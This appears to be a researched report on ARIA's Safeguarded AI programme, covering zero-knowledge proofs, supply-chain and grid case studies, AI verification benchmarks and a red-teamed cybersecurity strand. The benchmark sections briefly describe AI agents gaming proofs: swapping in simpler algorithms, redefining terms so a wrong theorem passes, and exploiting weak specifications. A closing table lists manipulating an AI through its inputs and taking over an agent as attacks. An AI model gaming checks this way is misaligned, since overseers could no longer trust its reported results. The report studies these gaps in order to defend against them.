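Even if everyone agrees on a specification, a regulator still needs to know that a proof is about the controller an operator has installed. One solution is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that in practice changes whenever anyone alters the controller. If the proof includes the fingerprint, the regulator can compare it with the fingerprint of the installed version. In the simplest case, the regulator also examines the controller to check the proof, and the company that made the controller may not want that.

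The project on privacy-preserving verification addresses this conflict, and ARIA names zero-knowledge proofs as one possible method. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is which. He hides them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.

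The friend learns nothing about which ball is which. He could have written down the whole exchange without her, because he already knew when he had swapped the balls. *VRMaaS* (2026), a paper on checking AI services, formalises this idea by calling a proof zero-knowledge if a program without the secret can produce records of the exchange that no efficient test can tell from real ones.

For a power grid, the public part of the statement could be the controller's fingerprint, the world model and the specification. The company would keep the controller and the certificate secret, and prove that it has a controller with that fingerprint and a certificate that meets all the conditions. The security of such short proofs generally depends on the prover having limited computing power, so the regulator must trust the cryptography as well as the checker.

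Keeping the world model secret would be riskier, because the regulator couldn't check it for mistakes. But attackers could use a detailed public model of the grid to find the grid's weakest points. A reasonable compromise might be to let the regulator inspect the model in confidence and give everyone else the zero-knowledge proof.

ARIA's reading list also includes work on "self-proving" models, AI models trained to convince a fixed verifier that each of their answers is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* explains that the verifier has to reject false claims from every possible prover, while the model only has to succeed on a large enough share of questions. If a model proves 90% of its answers, users can discard the other 10% and run little risk of accepting a wrong answer.

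*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes a "proof of inference" as certifying that a given model produced a given output. This is different from a proof that the output is correct. A grid operator could use a proof of inference to check that an instruction came from the certified controller and not from an altered copy.

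## Case studies in energy, supply chains and other physical systems

ARIA set up the cyber-physical strand to learn whether the people who run grids, factories and supply chains would want controllers with proven limits on risk, and what the proofs would have to cover. Nine teams shared about £5.4m, an average of £600,000 each. Their published work consists mainly of interviews, models and methods. No team appears to have published a checked guarantee for a system in use, or a measured saving.

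### What the teams had to deliver

In its call, ARIA presented the strand as a response to the claim that guaranteed safe AI has no economic value beyond that of mainstream AI. It invited applications from product developers, who would design a controller or a decision tool, and from customers, who would supply data and describe how they currently work.

The call added conditions to those in the 2024 thesis. The system had to be predictable in principle, which ruled out problems where a tiny difference at the start leads to very different outcomes later. AI's unreliability also had to be the obstacle to using it in the field. ARIA's list of possible fields included railway signals, wastewater, clinical trials and aircraft.

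Each developer had to produce the "curriculum" of test problems, which for a power grid might start with one street and end with a city. They also had to produce a list of requirements, data or a simulator, a way to evaluate controllers, and a plausible path to deployment. ARIA did not ask for proof certificates for controllers in this phase, because the tools to produce them did not exist yet.

The teams own the models and software they made. ARIA asked only for a non-commercial licence to use their data for research in the tooling and machine-learning strands, so outsiders can examine the results only if a team publishes them.

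ARIA's list of funded projects names all 22 theory projects but none of the nine cyber-physical teams. Announcements by HASH and the University of Oxford identify three of them.

| Project | Lead | Problem | Method | Published so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAILS | HASH | Medicine supply chains | Interviews and Petri nets | A report with six proposed applications; an open-source modelling library |
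| Business Process AI | Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, Oxford | AI that runs business processes | Probabilistic models checked with the PRISM software | A related method, tested on standard examples |
| SAGEflex | Thomas Morstyn, Oxford | Coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and batteries | AI agents that learn to act locally | A related training method |

Yoshida and Parker also work on SAILS, according to HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025), so the first two projects are not independent tests of the approach.

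### Medicine supply chains

HASH, the start-up that also works on the programme's interfaces, chose medicine supply chains because a vaccine that gets too warm may stop working and a treatment made from a patient's own cells has no spare. *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains* (Pickering, 2025) reported early findings from more than 35 practitioners. By the end of 2025, the team had held over 100 interviews with more than 80 people at over 40 companies, according to HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*.

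The interviewees described much the same problems. Specialists move data between large computer systems by hand, often in spreadsheets, and nobody records why they made a decision or when they made an exception to a rule. The companies' attitudes to AI differed far more. Some wanted supply chains that correct themselves, while others used AI to draft meeting minutes.

HASH also found that people often repeat an AI system's analysis by hand because they can't see its reasoning, even when the system rarely makes mistakes, so using the AI adds work instead of saving it. A proof certificate might make this repetition unnecessary, provided people trust the world model behind it.

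HASH and Oxford started with processes such as introducing a new product, setting safety stock levels and handling "temperature excursions", in which a shipment leaves its permitted temperature range. HASH then built a library of processes and worked with Oxford and other funded teams to turn them into mathematical models.

Petri nets suit some of the safety rules well. Suppose a token represents a batch of vaccine and can reach "delivered" only from "released". If only a quality inspector can put a token in "released", no sequence of events can deliver an uninspected batch. Engineers can prove this from the diagram without running a simulation.

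Temperature is harder to model because it changes continuously. In a post on Ink & Switch's programme notebook, Vilkinsons of HASH describes a kind of Petri net whose tokens carry quantities that drift at random. A batch can move from a vehicle to a warehouse in one step while its temperature and remaining shelf life change continuously. HASH builds these models with Petrinaut, an open-source library developed in the programme. Vilkinsons writes that these models can represent almost any cyber-physical system.

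Such general models are easier to simulate than to verify. If 10,000 independent simulated journeys include no spoiled delivery, engineers can be 95% confident that the chance of a spoiled delivery in the model is below about 0.03%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, they would need about three million journeys without a failure. A supermartingale certificate might prove that limit directly, but HASH does not appear to have published one.

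HASH's report proposes six applications in detail.

| Application | What the AI would decide | One of the safety conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature management | Whether to reroute or pause a shipment that is warming up | Never deliver a batch that has failed or needs assessment |
| Scaling up a recipe | Settings for a new batch on factory equipment | Stay within limits on temperature, heating rate, pressure and stirring speed |
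| Supplier management | Whether to audit or replace a supplier | Don't interrupt critical supplies by switching |
| Production planning | Production rates and expected transport times | Respect limits on staff and on equipment running time |
| Capacity planning | Which sites to add or close over 5–10 years | Avoid a significant shortfall |
| Disruption response | Whether to speed up, move or make more stock | Avoid disproportionate harm to particular places or patients |

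HASH wrote these conditions in ordinary language, and several need more work before anyone can prove them. For example, the AI must never recommend an action that increases the risk of an excursion. Suppose a planned delivery to a well-stocked clinic carries a 1% risk, and diverting it to a hospital that has run out carries a 2% risk. The rule forbids the diversion, although the hospital's patients need the medicine more. If the planned route already carries a 10% risk, the rule still allows it. As with the 2024 plan's limit on harm, what the rule allows depends on the baseline.

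Another condition requires the system to always detect excursions correctly, which no real sensor can do. Vilkinsons allows for this in his later post by letting each condition fail with some small probability ε, which someone must choose for each condition.

One of the capacity-planning conditions is also misworded. Read literally, it requires that "significant investment is made in increasing supply which is not required". HASH obviously means the opposite, and any planner would see that, but a verifier given this sentence as a formal specification would accept only plans that invest heavily in unneeded supply.

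HASH expects companies to adopt the technology in six steps. In the first four, they combine their data, write down how they make decisions, monitor operations, and predict problems. The AI recommends actions only at the fifth step, after simulating their consequences, and carries out some of them itself at the sixth. HASH thinks each step is valuable on its own, so a pilot could save a company money at the third step without testing the programme's central idea.

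Getting data is the most consistent obstacle. Factory machines may store their records only locally, suppliers may refuse to share their data, and some companies are too busy replacing their main software to try anything else. HASH offers pilot partners its platform for free and has made synthetic data for demonstrations, but it accepts that it needs a company's real data to tell whether a solution fits that company.

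In June 2026, HASH told ARIA that it was running pilots. Vilkinsons said an AI that is right 99% of the time is not good enough for getting medicines to hospitals. He said progress over the following year would mean moving "from technical foundations into real-world applications" with companies in fields such as medicine, chemicals, defence and food.

SAILS has formal models, and its safety conditions draw on what practitioners told the team. HASH has not published evidence that users have agreed on a formal version of those conditions, that anyone has checked a guarantee, or that a company relies on a certified controller in its daily work.

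### How PRISM turns a model into a guarantee

Yoshida and Parker's project concerns AI that manages office work, such as paying invoices or handling claims. They planned to use PRISM, a probabilistic model checker that Parker helped to create. PRISM takes a model of a process and calculates how likely an event is, whatever choices are made in the decisions the model leaves open.

Suppose an AI assistant handles invoices (the figures are invented). If it pays an invoice at once, the payment is wrong 2% of the time. If it asks a clerk, the clerk pays correctly 89.5% of the time, pays wrongly 0.5% of the time, and sends the invoice back for more information the other 10% of the time, after which the assistant chooses again. Nobody can predict the assistant's choices, so the model assigns no probabilities to them, which makes it a Markov decision process.

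Let p be the highest probability of a wrong payment that any pattern of choices can produce. Then

p = the larger of 0.02 and 0.005 + 0.1p.

The solution is p = 2%, because the worst thing the assistant can do is pay at once. PRISM solves equations like this for every state in the model. One common method starts with zero for each unknown and repeatedly puts the latest values into the right-hand side of the equations until they barely change.

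If the specification allows at most a 1% chance of a wrong payment, the assistant fails. The programmers could change the software so that the assistant must ask the clerk first and may pay directly only if the invoice comes back. The worst-case chance of a wrong payment is then 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.7%, so the assistant passes.

This limit holds whatever the assistant has learned, so nobody needs to look inside its neural network. But because PRISM doesn't analyse the network, it may reject a good assistant. The original assistant might have paid only simple invoices directly and almost never made a mistake.

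As with other guarantees, the answer depends on the error rates in the model. The calculation can also become too large when many invoices affect each other. PRISM is part of the trusted computing base unless it produces a certificate that a small checker can verify.

All of this requires a model of the program, and a model written by hand may not match the program. *Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types* (Junge, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how to derive one from the program's session types. A session type describes which messages a participant can send and receive, in what order and with what probabilities. It leaves out data such as the amount on an invoice, so where the program would use that data to make a choice, the type allows either option.

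The team, which includes Yoshida and Parker, translates the types into PRISM's language and proves that the translation preserves their behaviour. It also proves that the lower bounds PRISM computes for the types hold for the original program.

One of their examples has a worker that drives a counter up or down. The counter can grow without limit, so the program has infinitely many states, but the types ignore its value and give a finite model. Switching to counting down has a 10% chance of causing a deadlock, in which the program gets stuck. Switching back up has a 20% chance of ending the program successfully. In the worst case the worker keeps switching, and the chance x that it never gets stuck satisfies

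x = 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8x).

This gives x = 9/14, or about 64%, the limit that Junge and colleagues report. The real program may do better, because the counter's value may keep the worker from switching so often.

The researchers built the method into a tool called Prose and tested it on examples from PRISM's website and other research, rather than on a company's processes. Yoshida also leads a theory project on probabilistic protocols, which is closer to the paper's subject. The paper is therefore only indirect evidence of what the business-process project achieved.

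For the business-process project, the University of Oxford announced a workflow for analysing commercial AI tools, a set of safety benchmarks, and trials with industry. The method has formal models and calculated guarantees, but the team does not appear to have published a specification written with a company, a guarantee for a company's AI, or an account of the method being used in operation.

### Electric cars, heat pumps and batteries

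Millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries will join Britain's grid over the next decade. If they ran at the right times, they could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants. The SAGEflex project, which ran from 27 February 2025 to 26 May 2026, looked for a way to coordinate them. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* explains that a central computer could not handle the calculation and communication involved.

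The team's alternative is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each device learns by trial and error how to act on what it can observe locally. According to the Power Systems Architecture Lab's *ARIA SAGEflex*, grid operators have not adopted the method because it has no safety guarantees.

Local decisions can cause serious problems when many devices make the same one at once. Suppose 100 homes share a transformer that can supply 400 kilowatts, and each has a 7-kilowatt car charger (invented figures, ignoring all other demand). The transformer can handle 57 chargers at once. If each car charges 40% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of an overload at a given moment is about one in 5,000. But if all the cars have learned to charge when the price drops, a price drop will make them draw 700 kilowatts together. A world model that treats the cars as independent would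 miss this simultaneous demand, which is the main danger.

Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) published *GradMAP*, a method for this kind of problem, a month before the project ended. It gives every device its own neural network, which uses only local measurements and doesn't communicate with the others once it is in use. Training uses a differentiable mathematical model of how power flows through the local grid, which means the software can calculate how a small change in a device's behaviour would affect the grid.

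The training is "primal–dual", which means that the devices incur a penalty for breaking a limit, and the penalty rises as long as they keep breaking it. If the chargers overload the transformer in simulation, the penalty goes up and the networks learn to charge at different times. This pushes the devices towards safe behaviour, but it doesn't prove that they will behave safely in conditions outside the training data. Such a proof would still require verifying the trained networks together with the model of the grid.

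The physics of a local grid is well known, so SAGEflex had a better starting point for its formal model than HASH, which had to get much of its knowledge from people. The team also set out to produce rigorous safety specifications, a curriculum of test problems and a software platform. It does not appear to have published specifications approved by a grid operator, or to have controlled devices on a real network under a checked guarantee.

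### Estimated value and measured savings

HASH and the SAGEflex team both quote large sums to explain why their work matters. All of these sums describe the size of a problem or the results of other technology.

| Figure | What it describes | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| €4bn a year | Vaccines wasted in Europe's cold chain | IQVIA, cited by HASH |
| Over $35bn a year | Worldwide losses of medicines through temperature excursions | IQVIA, cited by HASH |
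| 10% higher yield, 30% fewer rejected batches | "Golden batch" methods in drug manufacturing | EY, cited by HASH |
| 10–20% more output from existing equipment | "Smart manufacturing" in general | Deloitte, cited by HASH |
| Up to 20% lower operating costs | Redesigned supply networks | BCG and McKinsey, cited by HASH |
| $270bn by 2040 | Lower worldwide spending on stronger grids, through flexible demand | International Energy Agency, cited by the Power Systems Architecture Lab |

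Two of the figures count all losses, including some that no controller could prevent, such as those from a refrigerated lorry breaking down far from any cold store. The others are measured or predicted gains from better data, planning and automation, and companies could get most of those gains without a proof certificate.

To answer the claim that ARIA wanted to challenge, somebody would have to isolate what the guarantee adds. Suppose an ordinary AI system could prevent 30% of Europe's vaccine waste and a certified one 35%. The guarantee would then be worth five percentage points, or €200m a year. But if companies refused to let an uncertified system make these decisions, the guarantee would be worth the full 35%, or €1.4bn. (Both percentages are invented.)

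The evidence is mixed on which case is closer to the truth. The SAGEflex team attributes operators' reluctance to a lack of guarantees, and HASH's interviewees did want more assurance than current AI gives them. But the main obstacles HASH lists for its pilots are inaccessible data, unrecorded knowledge and uncooperative suppliers, none of which a certificate would remove.

A controlled trial would be more informative than another estimate. HASH could assign similar shipments to two groups of planners, one using an ordinary forecasting tool and the other using a certified controller, then compare waste, delays and the time people spend checking recommendations.

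### Extensions and unfinished work

ARIA was considering extensions when it dropped the second phase, but its programme page does not name any team that received one.

HASH is the most likely to have received an extension. According to Vilkinsons's post, it still leads efforts to apply the programme's technology in production, now under the new applications strand, and it planned its 2026 pilots as the next stage of the same research. But neither HASH nor ARIA describes this work as an extension, and HASH also has a separate grant for interfaces. SAGEflex ended in May 2026, about two months after the date ARIA had set for the whole phase, but it had started later than ARIA planned and lasted the normal maximum of 15 months, so the later end date doesn't suggest an extension.

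The cancelled phase would have been open to new applicants as well as the original nine teams, and each winner would have worked in a different field. It would also have tested whether the programme's tools let teams write larger models of physical systems than they could write by hand.

The test problems have also lost much of their purpose. ARIA had promised to tailor the programme's AI systems to them, but it cancelled the machine-learning strand that would have built most of those systems. In its revised thesis, ARIA still names cyber-physical control as a possible application of the new tools. Other researchers could work on the problems from the first phase if the teams published them with the data and the results of existing controllers for comparison.

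## Benchmarks of how well AI writes verified software

The revised plan depends on AI making proofs much easier to produce. By late 2026, AI agents could solve nearly all the short verification tasks that most models had failed a year earlier, but the best agent in a test on whole programs finished only 27 of 43. Researchers have done much less to measure how well AI writes specifications, keeps proofs up to date, or handles programs that do several things at once.

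### What proofs cost without AI

At seL4's rate of about 344 lines per person per year, a cybersecurity team of two to four people would verify 860 to 1,720 lines in 15 months. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the proof effort for seL4 at about 20 person-years instead of ARIA's 27, which raises the range to 1,160 to 2,330 lines. The upper figure is still only a quarter of the size of seL4.

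ARIA also cites CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, which took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. That rate, almost 17,000 lines of proof per person-year, isn't directly comparable with the rate for seL4, which counts lines of program.

The proofs for seL4 come to roughly 200,000 lines, more than 20 for every line of code. AI is supposed to take over writing such proofs.

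### The vericoding benchmark

In "vericoding", an AI model receives a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus (which adds verification to Rust) and Lean. In Dafny and Verus, programmers put hints in the code and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. In Lean, they usually have to spell out more of the steps.

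One task is to write a function that adds two numbers written as lists of binary digits, lowest digit first. The result must contain only zeros and ones, and its value must equal the sum of the inputs. For example, adding 1, 1 (three) to 1 (one) could give 0, 0, 1 (four). The proof must cover lists of every length.

A script first searches the model's answer for known tricks, such as Lean's "sorry" placeholder. The verifier then checks the program and the proof. If either check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to five times for most tasks and ten for the hardest set.

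| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

ARIA cites the middle column in its cybersecurity call. A team would need to run all nine models on every task to match those figures.

The differences between languages are also hard to interpret. Zhao, Yang and colleagues point out in *AlgoVeri* that benchmarks for different languages usually contain different tasks, and they offer 77 algorithms with matching specifications in all three languages. Bursuc and colleagues translated many of their tasks between languages, but the ranking of the languages still depends on the tasks chosen. On the 62 tasks about very large numbers, the nine models together solved 48% in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus.

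### How a weak specification inflates a score

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of the successful solutions. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poorly translated ones. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the model had solved a different task from the one intended.

In another task, the model has to write the insert and remove functions for a heap, a data structure that returns its smallest element first. It also has to prove that removing the elements one by one produces a sorted list. If that were the only requirement, an insert function that discarded every element would pass, because an empty list counts as sorted.

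This task is one of 4,006 Lean tasks that Bursuc and colleagues left out of the 27% figure because their specifications were weaker. GPT-5 solved 38% of them, more than twice its rate on the other Lean tasks. One would expect this if weak specifications make tasks easier, but the two groups also differ in other ways.

Ordinary tests can expose some of these solutions, such as a heap that loses its contents. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that writes verified Dafny programs. Its developers also translate the programs into Python and run them against each problem's original tests.

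### Results since 2025

The Lean figures are out of date. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), GPT-5.4 solved 95% of a subset of 423 Lean specifications. The nine models of 2025 had together solved about 31% of the same subset.

Better models explain only part of the improvement. When Yao repeated the 2025 method with newer models, without letting them reason at length first, the results for closed American models stayed roughly the same. The large gain came when he let the model work as an agent, with up to 50 calls and a tool for searching Lean's mathematical library.

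Agents also do well on proofs from real projects. VeriSoftBench is a set of 500 theorems from 23 Lean code repositories, on subjects such as compilers and circuits. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) tested agents on 100 of them in October. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex solved between 93 and 100, depending on the model and settings. The cheapest of these runs cost $68 for all 100 tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort, Codex solved 93 and another agent program, OpenCode, solved 67.

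A stricter count, which excludes proofs that depend on axioms beyond Lean's standard ones or on an unproved lemma in the repository, gives 82 to 89. Some of those gaps existed before the agent started, but a proof that depends on them is still incomplete.

Lwin's own system adds a second AI agent to review each proof, because Lean's kernel can accept a proof of the wrong statement. The greatest element of a set, for example, must belong to the set and be at least as large as every other element. If an agent redefines "greatest" to mean only "belongs to the set", it can prove that 3 is the greatest element of {3, 7}. The theorem looks unchanged to anyone who doesn't notice the new definition.

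Whole programs are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) contains 43 Lean projects built from real software, with 2,705 specifications in total. The agent must write every function and prove every specification within 90 minutes. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight.

An average project has 63 specifications. If GPT-5.5 had failed each one independently 12.7% of the time, it would have completed such a project about once in 5,000 attempts. Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain projects. Ye and colleagues found that the unproved specifications often depended on the same few missing invariants, facts that stay true while a program runs. Retrying each specification separately would not help much, because the agent first has to discover the shared invariant.

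The agents sometimes made the proof easier by changing the program. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. It then proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 for the original algorithms. Slower code could be a problem for security software that has to run fast, and a proof would not rule it out unless the specification also limited running time.

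The figure of 27 is probably too low for late 2026, because OpenAI has released stronger models and a funded team would have months rather than 90 minutes.

### Proving seL4's theorems again

Two studies from 2026 tested AI on seL4 itself. People had already stated and proved thousands of theorems about seL4 in Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean. The researchers removed these proofs and asked a language model to write new ones.

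Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, with about 7 billion parameters, on some 200,000 proof steps with explanations. They tested it on 660 theorems from all ten parts of the seL4 proofs, none of which it had seen in this training. It proved 341 (51.7%) with up to 256 attempts at each, and 37.1% with five attempts. It did worse on the part that connects the design to the C code, where it proved 13 of 46 theorems.

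The researchers also gave the model the definitions and lemmas that the human proof of each theorem had used. On a group of 105 theorems, the model proved 57 with this help and 24 without it. A team verifying new software has no human proof to take the lemmas from, so the lower figure is probably closer to what it could expect from this model.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, reached 77.6% with a model of similar size. Their model proposes one proof step at a time, and other software repairs faulty steps and discards dead ends. For a theorem about adding two signed numbers, the model proposed 8,445 steps. About 44% led to a situation the search had already reached, and just over half of the rest led to statements with counterexamples, which left about 2,250 steps worth exploring. If the search fails, the system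 runs Isabelle's automatic proof tool as a last attempt. That tool alone proved 40.3%.

The 77.6% overstates how much work the system could save, because it mostly proved theorems with short proofs. The human proofs of those theorems make up only 36.2% of all the lines of human proof. When the human proof was longer than ten lines, the system succeeded about 20% of the time.

If verification effort is proportional to proof length, automating 36.2% of the lines would make a team about 1.6 times faster. Four people could then verify about 2,700 lines in 15 months instead of 1,720. The researchers also gave the system the beginning of each human proof, and estimated that it could then save experts 71.1% of their effort. That would make the team about 3.5 times faster and raise the total to nearly 6,000 lines. But this assumes that experts have already started each proof in the right direction,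 and both calculations ignore the time people spend on specifications.

Both systems use models far smaller than those behind Claude Code or Codex, partly because Zhang and colleagues wanted one that companies could run on their own machines. In a test by He and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both failed to prove the one seL4 theorem they were given, after inventing lemmas or misusing Isabelle's commands. One theorem tried on older models is weak evidence about what current agents could do.

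### Metron

The proofs of seL4 are public, so a model may have been trained on them. Zhang and colleagues found that about 94% of their model's successful proofs differed from the human ones, which makes simple copying unlikely. A model could still have learned the main idea of a proof and written it differently.

Galois, an American formal methods company, is building an evaluation framework called Metron that should avoid this problem. Its partners are the Kestrel Institute, which works on automated proof repair, and Kry10, a company that works with seL4. According to Galois' *Metron*, the money comes from ARIA's "Mathematics for Safe AI". Safeguarded AI belongs to that opportunity space, so the grant may be separate from the programme's £59m.

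Experts will write new problems based on industrial systems and keep them secret, so that AI companies can't train on them by accident. Galois also wants to measure different abilities separately instead of giving a single pass-or-fail score, to learn whether a failure comes from poor reasoning, a gap in training or unsuitable tools. It will publish the software and measures so that AI companies can use them in training.

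Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* explains that such measurements should show which abilities improve as models grow and which need special tools or training. ARIA needed much the same information in 2025 to decide whether the machine-learning strand was still worth funding. Galois does not appear to have published any Metron results yet.

Because Metron keeps its problems secret, outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Bursuc and colleagues found weak specifications by reading them, and anyone can do the same with a public benchmark. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. Metron could use this method without publishing its problems, but the method would not catch specifications that are too weak, since those are easy to satisfy.

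### What the benchmarks leave out

In all the tests above, people or other software had already written the specification. A funded team has to write its own, and nobody can automatically check whether it is right. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified. Some faults got past the proof tool, and the developers found them only by running standard tests, connecting the software to other programs, or having people read the specifications. For instance, a program could provably follow a specification that puts two message fields in the wrong order, and so be unable to communicate with other programs.

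The benchmarks also don't measure how well AI maintains a proof once it is finished. Real software keeps changing, and a small change to a function can invalidate proofs in many other files. Ye and colleagues name maintenance as a subject for future benchmarks. A suitable test would give an agent a verified program and a series of real changes, and measure how much time and computing the agent needed to restore the proof after each change.

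Another gap in the benchmarks is concurrency, where several parts of a program run at once and share memory. Suppose two parts each add 1 to a counter that stands at 5. If both read the 5 before either writes its result, both write 6, and the counter ends at 6 instead of 7. Each part is correct when it runs alone. Two parts with ten steps each can run in 184,756 orders, and the proof must cover them all. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks for Coq, the proof assistant used for CompCert, consist almost entirely of programs without concurrency. *Vero* also leaves out concurrent projects because they were hard to translate into Lean.

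*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using many Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The agents have written most of their work in Rocq (formerly Coq), and the project has reached 1.6 million lines, 16 times the length of CompCert's proofs. The line count doesn't measure productivity, since an agent may need far more lines than a person to prove the same thing.

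The xv6 agents share their work through text files and Git, tools that ARIA expects large numbers of agents to outgrow. Each agent has its own copy of the project and resolves conflicts when it merges its changes. The researchers still have to monitor how long the proofs take to check, because every slow proof delays the next round of work. ARIA's proof database is meant to reduce that delay, and xv6 would be a good project for comparing it with text files and Git.

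## Cybersecurity projects tested by a red team

In the benchmarks, a task ends when the checker accepts the proof. ARIA's cybersecurity strand adds a red team (a group paid to attack the software), which looks for a way in that the proof doesn't cover. ARIA has backed eight projects with £22m. It scheduled the first round of building and attacking to end in late October 2026, but does not appear to have published any results from it.

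### How a proof can stop an attack

Attackers currently have an advantage. Suppose outsiders can reach 100 of a company's programs, and each has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw that nobody has fixed. The chance that at least one program contains such a flaw is about 63%, and one may be enough for an attacker. Finding and fixing flaws one by one lowers the 1% but rarely brings it to zero.

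ARIA expects proofs to reverse this for attacks that consist only of sending data. One of its examples is Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers found in a widely used encryption library in 2014. To check that a connection was still open, a client sent a short message and stated its length, and the server sent the message back. An attacker could send one byte and claim to have sent 60,000. The server then returned that byte and nearly 60,000 more from its memory, which could include passwords.

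To prevent this, engineers could specify that the reply may contain only bytes from the client's message. The proof that the server meets this specification has two cases. If the stated length is no greater than the real length, the reply is safe. If it is greater, the proof fails until the programmers make the server reject the message. With that change, no message can leak memory in this way, even if an attacker has a million AI agents trying different ones.

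The proof also has to apply to the code that runs. Programmers often overwrite a password in memory when the program has finished with it. A compiler may delete this step because the program never reads that memory again, so the password stays there even though the source code was correct. ARIA therefore wants to extend proofs from source code to compiled programs, processor instructions and eventually hardware. It admits that engineers often lack the formal definitions they need, since processor manuals describe instructions in hundreds of pages of sometimes ambiguous prose.

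Some properties of compiled programs can already be proved. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

### Attacks the argument leaves out

ARIA excludes some attacks, such as phishing and compromised suppliers, and leaves them to other defences. It hopes defenders will have more time for these attacks once they have fewer software flaws to deal with.

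Sundararajan's *Black October* describes several incidents from a few days in October 2026. Two flaws in PHP, a language reportedly used by about 70% of websites, could let a remote user take control of a server by exploiting memory errors. A proof of memory safety would rule out this kind of flaw. People had raised the possibility of such an attack in 2004, but researchers only found a working one with the help of AI. Details leaked before a patch was ready, and the patch did not cover older versions of PHP.

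In the same week, somebody hacked a version of LiteLLM, an open-source package that other programs use to call AI models. ARIA's argument does not cover compromised suppliers, so it would not apply to a company that installed the altered version. In a third incident, certificates had weak private keys, which could let attackers impersonate websites. A proof would have helped there only if the specification required the keys to be hard to guess.

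Other attacks consist only of data, but an ordinary specification still doesn't rule them out. Suppose a server compares a password letter by letter and stops at the first mistake. It takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right, so an attacker who can measure the difference can work out the password one letter at a time. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 208 guesses instead of up to 209 billion. The server never gives a wrong answer, so a proof about its answers would not reveal the problem. The specification must also require that the response time doesn't depend on the password.

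ARIA's general argument excludes only physical side channels, such as a chip's power use. But its example of a verified server for TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, excludes all side channels from the proof. A team that followed the example could therefore leave the server open to an attack that the general argument is supposed to cover.

### HACMS

ARIA's main evidence that proofs can stop real attackers is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which DARPA ran in the 2010s. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, led the programme. Its teams built secure software for vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

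The teams used seL4, which divides a computer into compartments. The proof of seL4 shows that a program in one compartment can't read or change another's memory unless the designers have allowed it. They also rewrote parts of the flight software in languages that prevent common memory errors.

The red team had easily taken control of the quadcopter when it ran its original software. With the new software, the red team had six weeks and full access to the source code but found no way in. On the Little Bird, the red team started with control of a compartment that ran the Linux operating system and handled the camera. They could not get out of it or disrupt the flight.

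Nobody had verified Linux or the camera software. The engineers only needed to know that nothing in that compartment could interfere with the flight controls, which is much easier to prove than that Linux has no flaws. The proof of seL4 also assumed that the hardware worked as described and that the code that starts the kernel was correct. Proofs about a helicopter's software also don't prevent someone from jamming its radio.

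HACMS is fairly strong evidence because the red team had broken into the original software, so its later failure to break in can't be explained by a lack of skill alone. But the vehicles were a favourable case because their designers could decide in advance which programs would run and which of them could communicate, whereas a web browser has to run unfamiliar code from every site its user visits. The red team also had no AI models like those of 2026.

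### The call and the eight-week cycle

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20m for three to six building teams, at about £2.5m to £3.5m each, and one red team, at £2m to £3m. No organisation may do both jobs. The building teams receive research funding and keep ownership of their software. The red team has a service contract, with payments linked to each cycle.

ARIA wanted targets where a single flaw would expose many other systems. It was particularly interested in critical infrastructure, proof checkers, the computers that run AI models, and widely used software such as browsers. It also gave six examples to show how specific a proposal should be.

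| Example target | What the attacker can do | What the proof should guarantee | Outside the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control software for private networks that use WireGuard | Tamper with messages, add a device or take over a legitimate one | Devices find and reach only what the access policy allows | WireGuard itself; how people and devices get their identities |
| SSH server boundary | Send any data before logging in | No memory errors, and no session without a valid login | Cryptographic routines; operating system |
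| TLS 1.3 server | Control all network traffic | No false logins or weakened encryption | Cryptographic routines; operating system; side channels |
| Output checks for an AI system | Manipulate the AI through its inputs | Every output passes through every check | Whether each check gives the right answer |
| Proof-checking kernel | Submit specially made false proofs | The kernel accepts only valid proofs | The AI systems and other tools that write the proofs |
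| Runtime for AI agents | Take over an agent | The agent can use only what it has permission to use | Whether the agent behaves well |

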